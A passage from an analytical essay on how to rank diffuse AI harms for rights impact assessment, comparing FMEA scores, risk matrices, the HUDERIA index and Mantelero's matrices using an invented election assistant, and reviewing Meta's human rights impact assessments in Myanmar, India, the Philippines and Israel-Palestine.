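The word "specific" causes most of the difficulty. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that the most likely reading counts a risk only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Harm A might fail that test because newer models tend to make fewer factual mistakes. But a model that halves the error rate and answers ten times as many questions will give five times as many wrong answers. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination. The evidence on whether larger models are more biased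 is mixed, but the most advanced ones will probably have more uses, so their bias can do more damage.

The Code of Practice that accompanies these rules, published in July 2025, narrows the focus again by naming four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that they will do this reliably. Harm B would probably not count as manipulation, because nobody intended the slant.

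They propose four criteria of their own for systemic risk: the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread in ways that are hard to predict. They would not call an isolated falsehood systemic, even a grave one such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder. That seems right, but ten voters who miss a deadline have lost their votes even if the election isn't destabilised, so systemic risk can only supplement an assessment of individual rights.

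Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules, including both laws, mainly respond to illegality or clear individual harm, so they miss lawful systems that gradually change behaviour through ranking and nudging. Lund proposes stronger enforcement, better access to data and better tools for assessing risk rather than new legislation. But these measures would help with harm B only if regulators were willing to treat a slant as a risk.

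### Adding up in environmental practice

Environmental regulators have dealt with this problem for much longer. One gas well may do little damage to a forest, but a hundred would ruin it. In a cumulative effects assessment, the assessor starts with something people value, such as a river or a herd, adds up the effects of past, present and planned projects on it, and asks how much more harm it can withstand. For harm B, this would mean starting with public debate and examining all the assistants that voters use, instead of assessing each company's product separately.

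Smuha wants AI law to borrow three things from EU environmental law. Developers and deployers would publish impact assessments and let the public comment on them. A public agency would monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment. People could demand information or go to court without first showing that a system had harmed them personally. The monitoring agency would help most with harm B, because no company can see its competitors' conversations.

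Such procedures do not guarantee that anyone will add up the effects properly. In *Yahey v British Columbia*, decided on 29 June 2021, a Canadian court considered decades of logging, gas extraction and other development on the territory of the Blueberry River First Nations. The court found that the province had breached its treaty obligations by the amount of development it allowed without assessing the cumulative impacts, rather than by any single project. Smith and Jones (2021), writing for an environmental law organisation, describe the approvals as piecemeal and the result as "death by a thousand cuts". According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the judge concluded that the province's decision-making processes did not adequately consider cumulative impacts on treaty rights.

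*B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* (Terry, Fortier and colleagues, 2021) describes the Blueberry River ruling as the first in which a Canadian court found that cumulative effects had infringed treaty rights. According to MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nation Wins Treaty Rights Case*, the court ordered the province to stop authorising activities that unjustifiably infringed those rights and to negotiate "timely and enforceable mechanisms" for managing the impacts. The court suspended the ban on new authorisations for six months and left existing approvals in place.

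One case can't show how often cumulative effects assessment fails, and a court case is more likely to involve a failure than a success. But this case shows that a court can find that decisions together breached rights even when no single decision did, which answers part of the philosophical worry about sums. The Blueberry River First Nations had advantages that the assistant's users lack. They were an organised community with a treaty, and they could hold the provincial government responsible for the whole pattern because it had authorised the development. Users who get slanted answers don't know one another, and no authority approves every update to every AI assistant, so somebody would first have to be given the job of assessing the total.

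## Should harms be ranked by severity alone or by severity and likelihood?

A team ranking rights harms should usually consider severity first and then likelihood, as in human rights practice. But this order keeps a diffuse harm from being ranked too low only if severity includes the number of people affected, and the methods differ on whether it should. With the same scores, any of the election assistant's three harms can rank first, depending on the ranking rule.

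### One set of scores, several rankings

FMEA ranks failures by the Risk Priority Number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

As before, each score runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect. Here are some invented scores for the election assistant:

| Harm | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong registration deadlines | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
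| B: a slight political slant | 3 | 9 | 9 | 243 |
| C: more mistakes in minority languages | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |

Harm A had a detection score of 7 in the earlier FMEA example. It scores 3 here because the developer now tests deadline questions every day instead of checking a sample once a month. Its severity score is 9 here instead of 8, and two sensible teams could easily differ by that much.

The RPN puts the slant first and the lost votes a distant last, while severity alone gives exactly the opposite order. Other small changes to the rule produce other orders:

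| Rule | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | B (243) | C (210) | A (54) |
| RPN, with B's occurrence scored for a single answer | C (210) | A (54) | B (27) |
| Severity × occurrence | C (30) | B (27) | A (18) |
| RPN, with the detection scale reversed | A (144) | C (120) | B (54) |
| Severity alone | A (9) | C (6) | B (3) |

Harm B scores 9 for occurrence because nearly every description of a party is slanted. A team could instead score the chance that one slanted answer changes its reader's mind, and give it a 1. The RPN would then fall from 243 to 27, although the assistant is the same.

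Published work uses detection scales that run in opposite directions. *ABCD* (2024), which describes an anomaly detector for risk assessment, gives its highest detection score to the failures that are most likely to be detected, then multiplies the three scores as usual. A fault that is easy to catch therefore gets a higher priority than one that nobody can see. Anyone comparing scores from two companies needs to check which way each scale runs.

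An experienced FMEA team would not leave harm A at the bottom of the list. Quality Digest (2020) explains that the older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. To show why, it gives the example of a failure that can kill the customer (10 × 8 × 3) and one that causes a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10), which both have an RPN of 240.

The car industry body AIAG (2019) replaced the RPN with action priorities, which give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, according to Quality Digest. Engineers have therefore moved some way towards the human rights position. The change raises the priority of harm A but probably lowers that of harm B, whose low severity now counts for more.

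Formulas like the RPN have also reached AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The middle bracket stands for severity but leaves out how serious the harm is and how many people it reaches. A hazard that develops gradually also scores lower than a sudden one, which reduces the scores of most diffuse harms. The evaluation gave the framework 0 per cent for defining its method precisely, partly because it is unclear how the company arrives at each component score.

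### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

FMEA scores are ordinal, so a severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the gap between 3 and 6 need not equal the gap between 6 and 9. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that multiplication is not defined on such scales. It finds the severity scale especially troublesome because annoyances, lost secondary functions, lost primary functions and safety failures all share one scale from 1 to 10.

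The election scores show the problem, which is that the RPN ranking can change even when the order of severity doesn't. If the team gave harm C a severity of 7 instead of 6, it would still be less severe than harm A and more severe than harm B, but its RPN would rise to 245 and overtake harm B's.

The steps between RPNs are also uneven. One extra point for detection adds 100 to the RPN of a failure that scores 10 for both severity and occurrence, but only 1 to the RPN of a failure that scores 1 for both. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) notes that no RPN can fall between 900 and 1,000, and that 2 × 6 × 10 and 8 × 5 × 3 both equal 120 even though the first failure is trivial and the second is grave.

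The same work partly defends the RPN on the grounds that it measures priority, not risk. An engineer with limited time must choose which failures to address first, and a rough number may be good enough to put a failure scoring 900 ahead of one scoring 30, though it is too imprecise to separate 243 from 210.

Some methods add the scores instead. This makes sense if each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, as with earthquake magnitudes. For the election assistant, the sums are 21 for harm B, 18 for harm C and 14 for harm A, which is the same order as the RPN gives. So the rankings disagree more because of what the team decides to score than because of bad arithmetic.

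Detection is the most doubtful factor to include in the ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* asks whether the risk of a hazard is "less severe just because we can detect it". Detecting harm A does help if the developer can warn people before registration closes. But a developer can detect the disparity in harm C perfectly and still do nothing about it. The detection score is more useful for identifying harms that nobody is measuring yet, such as B and C.

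### Risk matrices can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Instead of multiplying the two, the assessor looks up a label such as "low" or "high" in the cell where they meet, though that label can be wrong.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain an objection that Cox published in 2008. Take a matrix with four cells, in which frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1 and count as high above 0.5. A hazard that is high on one side and low on the other gets the label "medium". Now suppose that severe hazards are always rarer, so that frequency and severity add up to 0.75:

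| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Label | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The matrix gives the smaller risk the higher label. Cox concluded that in such cases an assessor could do better by guessing at random.

The problem arises when the most severe hazards are also the least likely. The election assistant's harms follow this pattern exactly. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

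Researchers tested the objection on twelve infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the risk matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. It was very coarse, though, because the largest risk labelled "low" was 1,000 times the smallest. The matrix ranked a larger risk below a smaller one only when the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They recommend keeping risk matrices but using them to inform decisions rather than drive them.

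This is only mildly reassuring, because twelve infections are a small test and the "true" risks in the comparison depended on severity values that the researchers had assigned themselves. For diffuse harms, a worse limitation is that a matrix gives no way to say how many low risks amount to a medium one, a warning that Vatanpour and colleagues quote from an international standard on risk assessment. If an assessor rates a single slanted answer as "low" risk, the rating stays the same even if the assistant repeats that answer millions of times.

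### Expected risk needs an exchange rate

Multiplication is legitimate when the numbers are real probabilities and real amounts of harm. The usual formula, which Gasiola and colleagues discuss as one reading of the EU AI Act, adds up every possible event E:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

P(E) is the probability of the event and s(E) is the severity of the harm it would cause. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000 units and otherwise nothing happens, the expected risk is 300.

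In the earlier example, the assistant was likely to give about fifty wrong deadlines in five million conversations. Suppose it also gives 500,000 slanted descriptions of parties. The slanted descriptions (Harm B) then have the greater expected risk if each is more than one ten-thousandth as bad as a wrong deadline.

Nobody knows how to measure that. The calculation is still useful because it makes explicit a judgement that is hidden in the RPN's scores of 3 and 9, and people can debate a stated figure of one ten-thousandth. The calculation also leaves out the party's loss of a fair hearing, which the team would have to add as a separate event.

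Gasiola and colleagues also object that a very severe harm with a tiny probability can have a low expected risk. The AI Act doesn't work that way. For example, it prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely each use is to harm somebody. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implicitly prioritizes severity.

### What "severity first" leaves out

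In human rights practice, severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how hard it is to put right). The ranking rule has no official formula, but it amounts to this:

1. Judge the severity of each harm from its scale, scope and irremediability.
2. Put the more severe harm first.
3. If two harms are about equally severe, put the more likely one first.

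There are good reasons to rank harms by severity first and consider likelihood last. Estimates of how likely a new system is to cause harm are often guesses, and a company has an incentive to guess low. A right is also supposed to limit what others may do to a person, so a low probability does little to excuse a grave violation. But if assessors apply this rule mechanically, a one-in-a-billion chance of a lost vote ranks above a certain and lasting disparity between languages, which is hard to defend.

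Gasiola and colleagues describe a version that a regulator with limited resources might use. The regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the harms above it. With a threshold of 5, harms A and C would go forward and harm B would drop out. If the regulator started with likelihood instead, harm A would drop out and harm B would go forward with harm C.

The severity threshold is especially bad for harm B, because the regulator would discard this harm before anyone found out how common it was. Harm B falls below the threshold because its score of 3 reflects only how grave a slanted answer is for one reader. An assessor who judged severity properly would also count how many readers it affects.

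### HUDERIA: adding up gravity and people

One attempt to count them comes from a proposal that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute submitted to the Council of Europe in September 2021. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it wanted a way to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as HUDERIA. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed a Risk Index Number (RIN):

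Severity = gravity + number of people affected

RIN = severity + likelihood

| Component | Scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 moderate or minor; 2 serious; 3 critical; 4 catastrophic |
| People affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000; 1 for up to 100,000; 1.5 for up to a million; 2 for more |
| Likelihood | 1 unlikely; 2 possible; 3 likely; 4 very likely |

The total runs from 2.5 to 10. A RIN of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

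Suppose that the wrong deadlines reach fifty people, the slant reaches more than a million, and 40,000 people use the assistant in a minority language. A team might score the harms like this:

| Harm | Gravity | People | Severity | Likelihood | RIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 (low) |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 (very high) |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 (moderate) |

Harm B now ranks first on severity, before the team adds likelihood. It gets a 2 for gravity because the proposal's definition of a serious harm includes damage to the "information and communication environment". If the team considered only one reader and one answer, it might score gravity as 1, and harm B's severity would fall to 3, below harm A's.

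The result also depends on counting people separately for each harm. The proposal instead uses one number for all of a system's harms, taken from a question about how many people the whole system would affect if the project grew as planned. Scope therefore can't distinguish one harm of a system from another. All three harms would get a 2 for people, and harm A would have the highest severity, at 5 against 4 for each of the others.

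Harm A's likelihood is just as unstable. A team that asks whether the assistant will misinform anyone before polling day would have to choose "very likely", which would raise the RIN from 4.5 (low) to 7.5 (high).

To illustrate their proposal, Leslie and colleagues write that a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people comes out as high risk. But their formula gives it a score of 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

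The index is meant only as a first estimate, to help a team decide how much consultation and safety work a project needs. The team is asked to check even a low result with experts and stakeholders. In the full assessment that follows, the team considers how far people can recover from the harm and either leaves out likelihood or treats it as secondary, in line with UN guidance.

Mantelero criticizes the index for letting severity contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4 without explaining the ratio. A second criticism is that the gravity scale treats every critical harm as enduring and every serious harm as temporary, although some serious harms are irreversible. The loss of a vote, for example, is far from catastrophic but can't be reversed.

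Mantelero's most important criticism for harm C is that the population bands are fixed. If a health system discriminates against everyone with a rare disease that only 5,000 people have, the harm gets the lowest score for people affected. A harm to everyone who speaks a language with 5,000 speakers would get the same score. Mantelero would use the percentage of the group at risk instead. That is better for small minorities, but a percentage alone can't distinguish 5,000 people from five million, so an assessor should probably report both the percentage and the number.

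The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) drops the index. It tells assessors to consider scale, scope, reversibility and probability, but leaves them to decide whether and how to combine the four. Any combined measure may take account of harms that are slight for each person but reach many people, as well as grave harms that reach few. Scope includes how long the effects last, and assessors are also to ask whether the system could do wider damage alongside other systems with a similar purpose. That question would be useful if several companies' assistants leaned towards the same political party.

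These are better prompts for harm B than anything in the original index. But the methodology isn't binding, and it doesn't adopt the severity-first rule. The Council of Europe says a team should consider both probability and severity when choosing what to fix first. Different developers could multiply the two, add them, or simply discuss them.

### Mantelero's matrix keeps each right separate

For the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, Mantelero proposes a set of matrices that use labels instead of numbers:

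- Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning the share of the group at risk that the harm could reach.
- Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome and reverse it.
- The risk to each right combines likelihood with severity.

At each step the assessor looks up the combination in a grid. Mantelero favours four levels (low, medium, high and very high), partly because an even number leaves no middle option for people who can't decide. Experts would design the grid for the particular system and record their reasons.

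The election assistant's harms might get these labels:

| Harm | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | High | Very high |
| B | Very high | Very high | Low | High |
| C | Medium | Very high | Medium | Medium |

Mantelero's method counts exposure, the number of people affected, under likelihood, whereas UN guidance and the Council of Europe's methodology count scope under severity. This difference could change how harm B is ranked. An assessor who takes severity from Mantelero's matrix and then applies the severity-first rule will leave out the number of people affected. Mantelero's method avoids this because it always combines severity and likelihood.

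The matrix produces a separate result for each right. Mantelero rejects any overall score because good data protection can't make up for a credit-scoring system that discriminates. The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Tool does use an overall score. By Mantelero's count, effects on fundamental rights can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points in its raw score, while data management can contribute 44. If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the points for mitigation, the tool cuts its raw score by 15 per cent, and Mantelero finds no evidence for either figure.

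Reporting the election assistant's results separately would stop the developer from using excellent work on deadlines to offset poor answers in minority languages. A chart of all the results can help the team decide where to start. But a team could easily rate all three harms "high", and the matrix would not help it choose among them.

### Can anyone put a number on a right?

Some legal scholars object to all of these formulas. Money is the usual unit for comparing harms, but it makes little sense for freedom of expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in monetary terms. The same interference with a right can also affect people very differently. And if rights set limits on what companies may do, measuring a violation to weigh it against profits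 may already imply that those limits are negotiable.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts measure interferences with rights all the time. One EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. More often, judges assess how serious an interference is, without setting a sum of money, to decide whether a restriction is proportionate. An assessor can do the same with an ordinal scale by judging one interference more serious than another. Mantelero agrees that discrimination can't be measured the way a thermometer measures temperature, but still considers ordered labels workable.

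The reply refutes the claim that rights allow no comparison at all. Most people would agree, without needing a unit of measurement, that losing a vote is more serious than reading one slanted paragraph. Ordinal comparison is also enough when one harm is worse than another in every respect.

Ordering harms by gravity and by number of people affected isn't enough to rank harms A and B, because one is graver and the other reaches far more people. Somebody has to decide how many more people the less grave harm must reach to outweigh the graver one. The labels in a matrix make this decision less visible, but whoever fills in the grid still makes it.

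Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, would replace scores with legal argument. An assessor describes scenarios of how people might use the system, moving from general to detailed, and works out which rights each one promotes or damages. Where rights conflict, the assessor uses proportionality to decide which prevails. The reasoning is "defeasible", meaning a conclusion stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it.

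For the election assistant, a team might start by ranking lost votes above slanted answers, but evidence that the slant could decide a close election might lead them to drop that ranking. This approach suits contested harms because critics can challenge a particular reason instead of guessing why a team chose a score of 3. But Ferrigno and colleagues offer only foundations, and leave the formal model and algorithms to future work. A company with hundreds of possible harms would probably still want a quick way to sort them first.

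### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may engage in "risk hacking", choosing whichever definition of risk gives their system a low score. The AI Act gives them a reason to do this, because a provider whose system falls into one of the Act's listed high-risk areas can avoid the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that assessment itself, and the EU has not prescribed a formula for it.

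The developer could reduce Harm B's RPN from 243 to 9 through defensible scoring choices, without lying or changing the assistant. Scoring occurrence for a single answer would lower the RPN to 27. The developer could then rate the most likely outcome for one reader, as US guidance for nursing homes recommends, which would lower the severity from 3 to 1 and the RPN to 9.

Gasiola and colleagues describe an incentive but don't document a company acting on it. A regulator may have the opposite incentive and prefer a definition that brings more systems under its supervision. Severity-first ranking reduces the opportunity to act on these incentives by making probability less important, but a company can still choose how to define severity, whom to count and where to set the threshold.

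Their suggestion of requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability would help, and it could extend to severity and scope. For harm B, the developer would have to publish the figures for one answer alongside those for the whole election period. It would also help to fix the scales before scoring and to publish the separate scores along with any total. An outsider who sees a severity score of 1 can ask whose loss the developer was rating, but "RPN 9" alone gives no basis for a challenge.

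## What do evaluations of corporate human rights impact assessments show?

Human rights impact assessments can reveal a disparity that no single user could see, but there is little evidence that they reduce harm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the best documented ones in technology from outside assessors. In one, the assessors used internal data to find that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. In another, the assessors did not examine the main allegation of political bias. Even when assessors identified a problem, Meta sometimes took years to act or decided not to.

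### Most evaluations check the process

In 2017, Götzmann, in *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Business Activities*, wrote that she knew of no empirical study that had systematically evaluated how well assessments of particular sites or projects worked. People used the name for anything from a short desk review to an investigation lasting months, which made the question hard even to ask. Götzmann proposed five criteria for a good assessment:

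- It applies international human rights standards.
- It considers the full scope of the effects.
- The process itself respects human rights, for example by including the people affected.
- It makes those responsible accountable.
- It deals with effects according to their severity.

An outsider could check much of this from documents and a few interviews. But someone would have to measure the harm before and after an assessment to find out whether the assessment protected anyone.

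Evidence of that kind still seems scarce in other industries. *The World Still Awaits a Proper Evaluation of Human Rights Due Diligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, discusses a collection of companies' examples and finds only a few with enough detail about real-world effects to evaluate. In one that it counts as a success, FMO, a bank in The Hague, raised concerns about drivers who hauled crops long distances on bad roads. Drivers know when a road is dangerous, so this example is a poor guide to harms that nobody notices.

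Assessors developed much of their practice on single sites, such as a mine or a plantation, according to OpenGlobalRights' *How can human rights impact assessments contribute to responsible business conduct?*. They can visit a mine's neighbours but not everyone who uses an online service. Even at a single site, short deadlines and small budgets often limit participation. Assessments run by communities usually involve more of the people affected, but companies and governments that took no part may ignore the recommendations.

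Modern Slavery PEC, a UK research centre, says that laws requiring due diligence may improve awareness, disclosure and companies' internal processes, but it finds very little empirical evidence in English on whether they prevent or remedy abuse. This may be because the laws are recent, little monitoring has been funded, and outcomes are hard to measure. *A step in the right direction, or more of the same?* (Dupont, Pietrzak and Verbrugge, 2024), a systematic review of the research, described the evidence as only gradually emerging.

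Walk Free's *Beyond Compliance* (2025) compares corporate reporting under Norwegian, French and German due diligence laws with reporting under laws that require only transparency. It calls due diligence laws the "gold standard" if governments design and enforce them well, though the quality of the statements varied. This comparison can't show whether the laws reduced abuse, because a company can publish a better statement without changing how it treats people.

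### Meta's assessments

An assessment of a deployed language model would be the best comparison for the election assistant. Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, mention an assessment Microsoft did of its AI applications, but according to BSR, no such assessment was public in full by early 2025. Meta's assessments cover social media in particular countries or crises, but they are still useful because automated systems do much of the finding, removing and ranking of posts.

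Meta commissioned and paid for all four of these:

| Subject | Assessor | Outsiders consulted | Work ended | What Meta released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | BSR | About 60 people | September 2018 | The full report, in November 2018 |
| Philippines | Article One, a consultancy | Interviewees and 2,000 surveyed users | July 2020 | Findings and a response, in December 2021 |
| India | Foley Hoag, a law firm | 40 interviewees and more than 2,000 people surveyed | June 2021 | Four pages, in July 2022 |
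| Israel and Palestine | BSR | Interviewees in the region and elsewhere | April 2022 | Findings and recommendations, in September 2022 |

### Myanmar: too late, and about posts

BSR started work in Myanmar in May 2018. By then, military-led attacks had driven more than 650,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. UN investigators later found that the government had committed genocide. Officials, soldiers and prominent monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) acknowledges that local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012.

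Latonero and Agarwal argue that Facebook (now Meta) should have carried out a baseline assessment before it entered Myanmar, which they say would have identified the discrimination against the Rohingya and the laws that silenced critics. They are probably right, since both were well documented. But it is less clear that Facebook would have acted on the results. Civil society leaders travelled to its California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 to explain the danger, and by Latonero and Agarwal's account the company almost entirely ignored them.

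They also identify two gaps in the scope. BSR did not examine how News Feed, the system that ranks what each user sees, might have amplified hatred, and it did not connect Facebook's decisions in Myanmar to the long persecution of the Rohingya.

The gap about News Feed matters more for diffuse harms. Most of the security risks that BSR lists involve a harmful post or account that Facebook fails to find and remove. That wording covers a call to violence, but not a ranking system that shows millions of people slightly more hostile posts, none of which breaks a rule. An STPA analyst would probably have drawn News Feed as a controller, since it selects what users see and receives their reactions as feedback, and would then have had to ask when those selections could be unsafe.

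BSR recommended research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar, so it considered distribution to some extent. But it said that judging how well Facebook carried out its policies was outside its scope. It reviewed many policies and processes without auditing whether they worked.

BSR found that Facebook contributed to violations of free expression in Myanmar when it removed legitimate posts by mistake, but judged that it was only "linked" to violence and discrimination through its users' actions. Latonero and Agarwal's criticism therefore goes too far on one point, when they write that BSR found Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human rights harm there.

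That judgement matters because the UN Guiding Principles don't expect a company to remedy a harm to which it is only linked. John Ruggie, who developed them, took a stricter view of Facebook ten days after it published the report. Latonero and Agarwal quote his argument that getting a grave case wrong once or twice is different from a "persistent refusal to substantially change", and that such a refusal makes a company a contributor to the harm. Facebook failed to heed warnings for years, which fits that description fairly well.

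In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR explained that it concentrated on what could protect people in future because UN investigators had already documented the past. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating their work, but it doesn't justify leaving out News Feed, which would go on ranking posts. A critic complained in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) that BSR's report "neatly sidesteps" the difficult questions the UN's investigation raised.

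Meta's own account is more positive. Warofka (2018), a policy manager at the company, accepted in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that it had not done enough before 2018. He reported that it had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages as reviewers. It had also begun to reduce the distribution of some violent and dehumanising content before anyone reviewed it, and planned to do the same with sensational posts. These ranking changes leave the basic design of News Feed alone.

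The company also published figures on hate speech in Myanmar:

| Period | Share of the hate speech it acted on that Facebook found before users reported it |
|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 13% |
| April to June 2018 | 52% |
| July to September 2018 | 63% |

Most of the improvement came before BSR had finished, so we can't credit much of it to the assessment. The figures also exclude hate speech that nobody found. If Facebook acted on 64,000 items and missed a million, it could still report 63 per cent.

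Publication went better than the other steps. Facebook released the full report within about two months, which is why outsiders can find these faults.

### India: the allegation nobody examined

In India, critics alleged that Facebook moderated hateful content in a way that favoured the ruling party. This is the closest real case to harm B, the election assistant's slight political slant. The allegation is contested, and no decision about a single post could prove it.

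Foley Hoag interviewed 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society, several of whom raised allegations of bias. According to Meta's summary, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook accused of whitewashing long awaited human rights report on India*, the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed". Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* objects that Meta never explained why.

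Interviews could not have settled the question anyway. That required a large sample of comparable posts by supporters of different parties, and a comparison of how often and how quickly Facebook removed them. Meta had the records needed for this. It is unclear whether Foley Hoag asked for them, or whether its instructions excluded the subject. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) cites press reports that civil society groups feared Facebook was narrowing the report by raising technical objections and demanding more data.

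Meta never released the full report, so outsiders cannot check. It published a four-page summary in its first human rights report, adding that this did not mean it accepted any of the findings or the method. The summary says that Foley Hoag made recommendations on content moderation, product changes and oversight, but does not list them. Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish more.

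In *Meta must disclose India's Human Rights Impact Assessment*, Access Now points out that Meta had already published 62 pages on Myanmar and more than 100 on its plans for encrypted messages. Access Now considers Meta's refusal to disclose the India assessment disrespectful to the people who took part, who cannot find out what became of their evidence.

Meta defended withholding the analysis on security grounds. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's disclosures should not put people at risk, and critics of a government can be in real danger if someone identifies them. But under the same Principles, a company should also publish enough for others to judge whether its response is adequate. ARTICLE 19's *Meta* accepts the security concern but argues that it justifies removing particular details, not withholding the analysis. ARTICLE 19 has the better argument, because a list of recommendations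 to Meta could surely omit the interviewees' names.

### The Philippines: asking 2,000 users

Article One combined interviews with a survey of 2,000 Facebook users in the Philippines. The survey improved participation because it can reach people who have never complained to anyone, while interviews tend to reach people who belong to organisations.

But a survey of this size would still be poor at detecting thin harms. A problem that affects one user in a thousand would appear in about two of the 2,000 responses. A language minority making up 5 per cent of users would supply about 100 respondents. If six of them reported a wrong removal, compared with the two expected at the majority's rate, the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey would also miss harms that people don't notice, and everyone who doesn't use Facebook or has stopped using it.

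The work produced 40 recommendations and at least one change that an outsider can trace to it. Meta introduced new policies against some forms of mass harassment, which it says were inspired by experiences described in the report. Meta also prepared for the 2022 presidential election by training civic groups and supporting local fact-checkers, as Article One had advised.

Meta's response on languages was weaker. Article One recommended more investment in language skills so that Meta could review possible terrorist content more accurately. Meta replied that it had moderators for Filipino and Cebuano and would consider how to prioritise other languages. The Philippines has more than a hundred languages, so this reply did not resolve a disparity much like harm C, the assistant's extra mistakes in minority languages. Meta's statement gives no error rates to show how large the disparity was.

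Article One finished almost two years before the election, which gave Meta time to act on its advice. The public had to wait another 17 months for the findings.

### Israel and Palestine: what internal data made visible

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board recommended an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. For the study, BSR interviewed people on all sides, examined individual cases and reviewed internal data.

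BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, even after adjusting for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers. Hebrew content had the opposite problem, with more rule-breaking posts left up. The causes were quite ordinary:

- Meta had an automated classifier to find hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.
- The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect.
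- Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand that dialect.
- Meta lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

This could happen without anyone intending it, and a user whose post disappeared could not have discovered it. The people BSR interviewed suspected a pattern, which the data helped confirm. After the report came out, Marwa Fatafta of Access Now said there was now evidence to prove it.

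The data had a serious gap, though. Meta had no figures for how much content in each country actually broke its rules. BSR therefore could not say what the right rate of removal would have been, or adjust for any difference in how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. These invented figures show why that matters:

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts removed | 200 | 50 |
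| Posts removed by mistake | 20 | 5 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 users | 20 | 5 |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 10% | 10% |

In this example, Arabic speakers lose four times as many legitimate posts, although each removal is equally likely to be right in either language. Comparing the number of legitimate posts lost shows who bears the burden, which matters most for users' rights. Comparing the accuracy of removals helps an engineer find the cause, which here would be the number of posts Meta removes, not the accuracy of its decisions. An assessor of harm C should ask for both comparisons. BSR published neither kind of rate, saying the data was not good enough for formal disclosure, so outsiders know the direction of the disparity but not its size.

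BSR also had to define "bias", since the Oversight Board had not. It separated intentional bias, of which it found no evidence, from unintentional bias, of which it found several instances. Rights groups welcomed the report but rejected the distinction as it applied to Meta. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they blamed the company's "constant and deliberate actions" against Palestinian voices.

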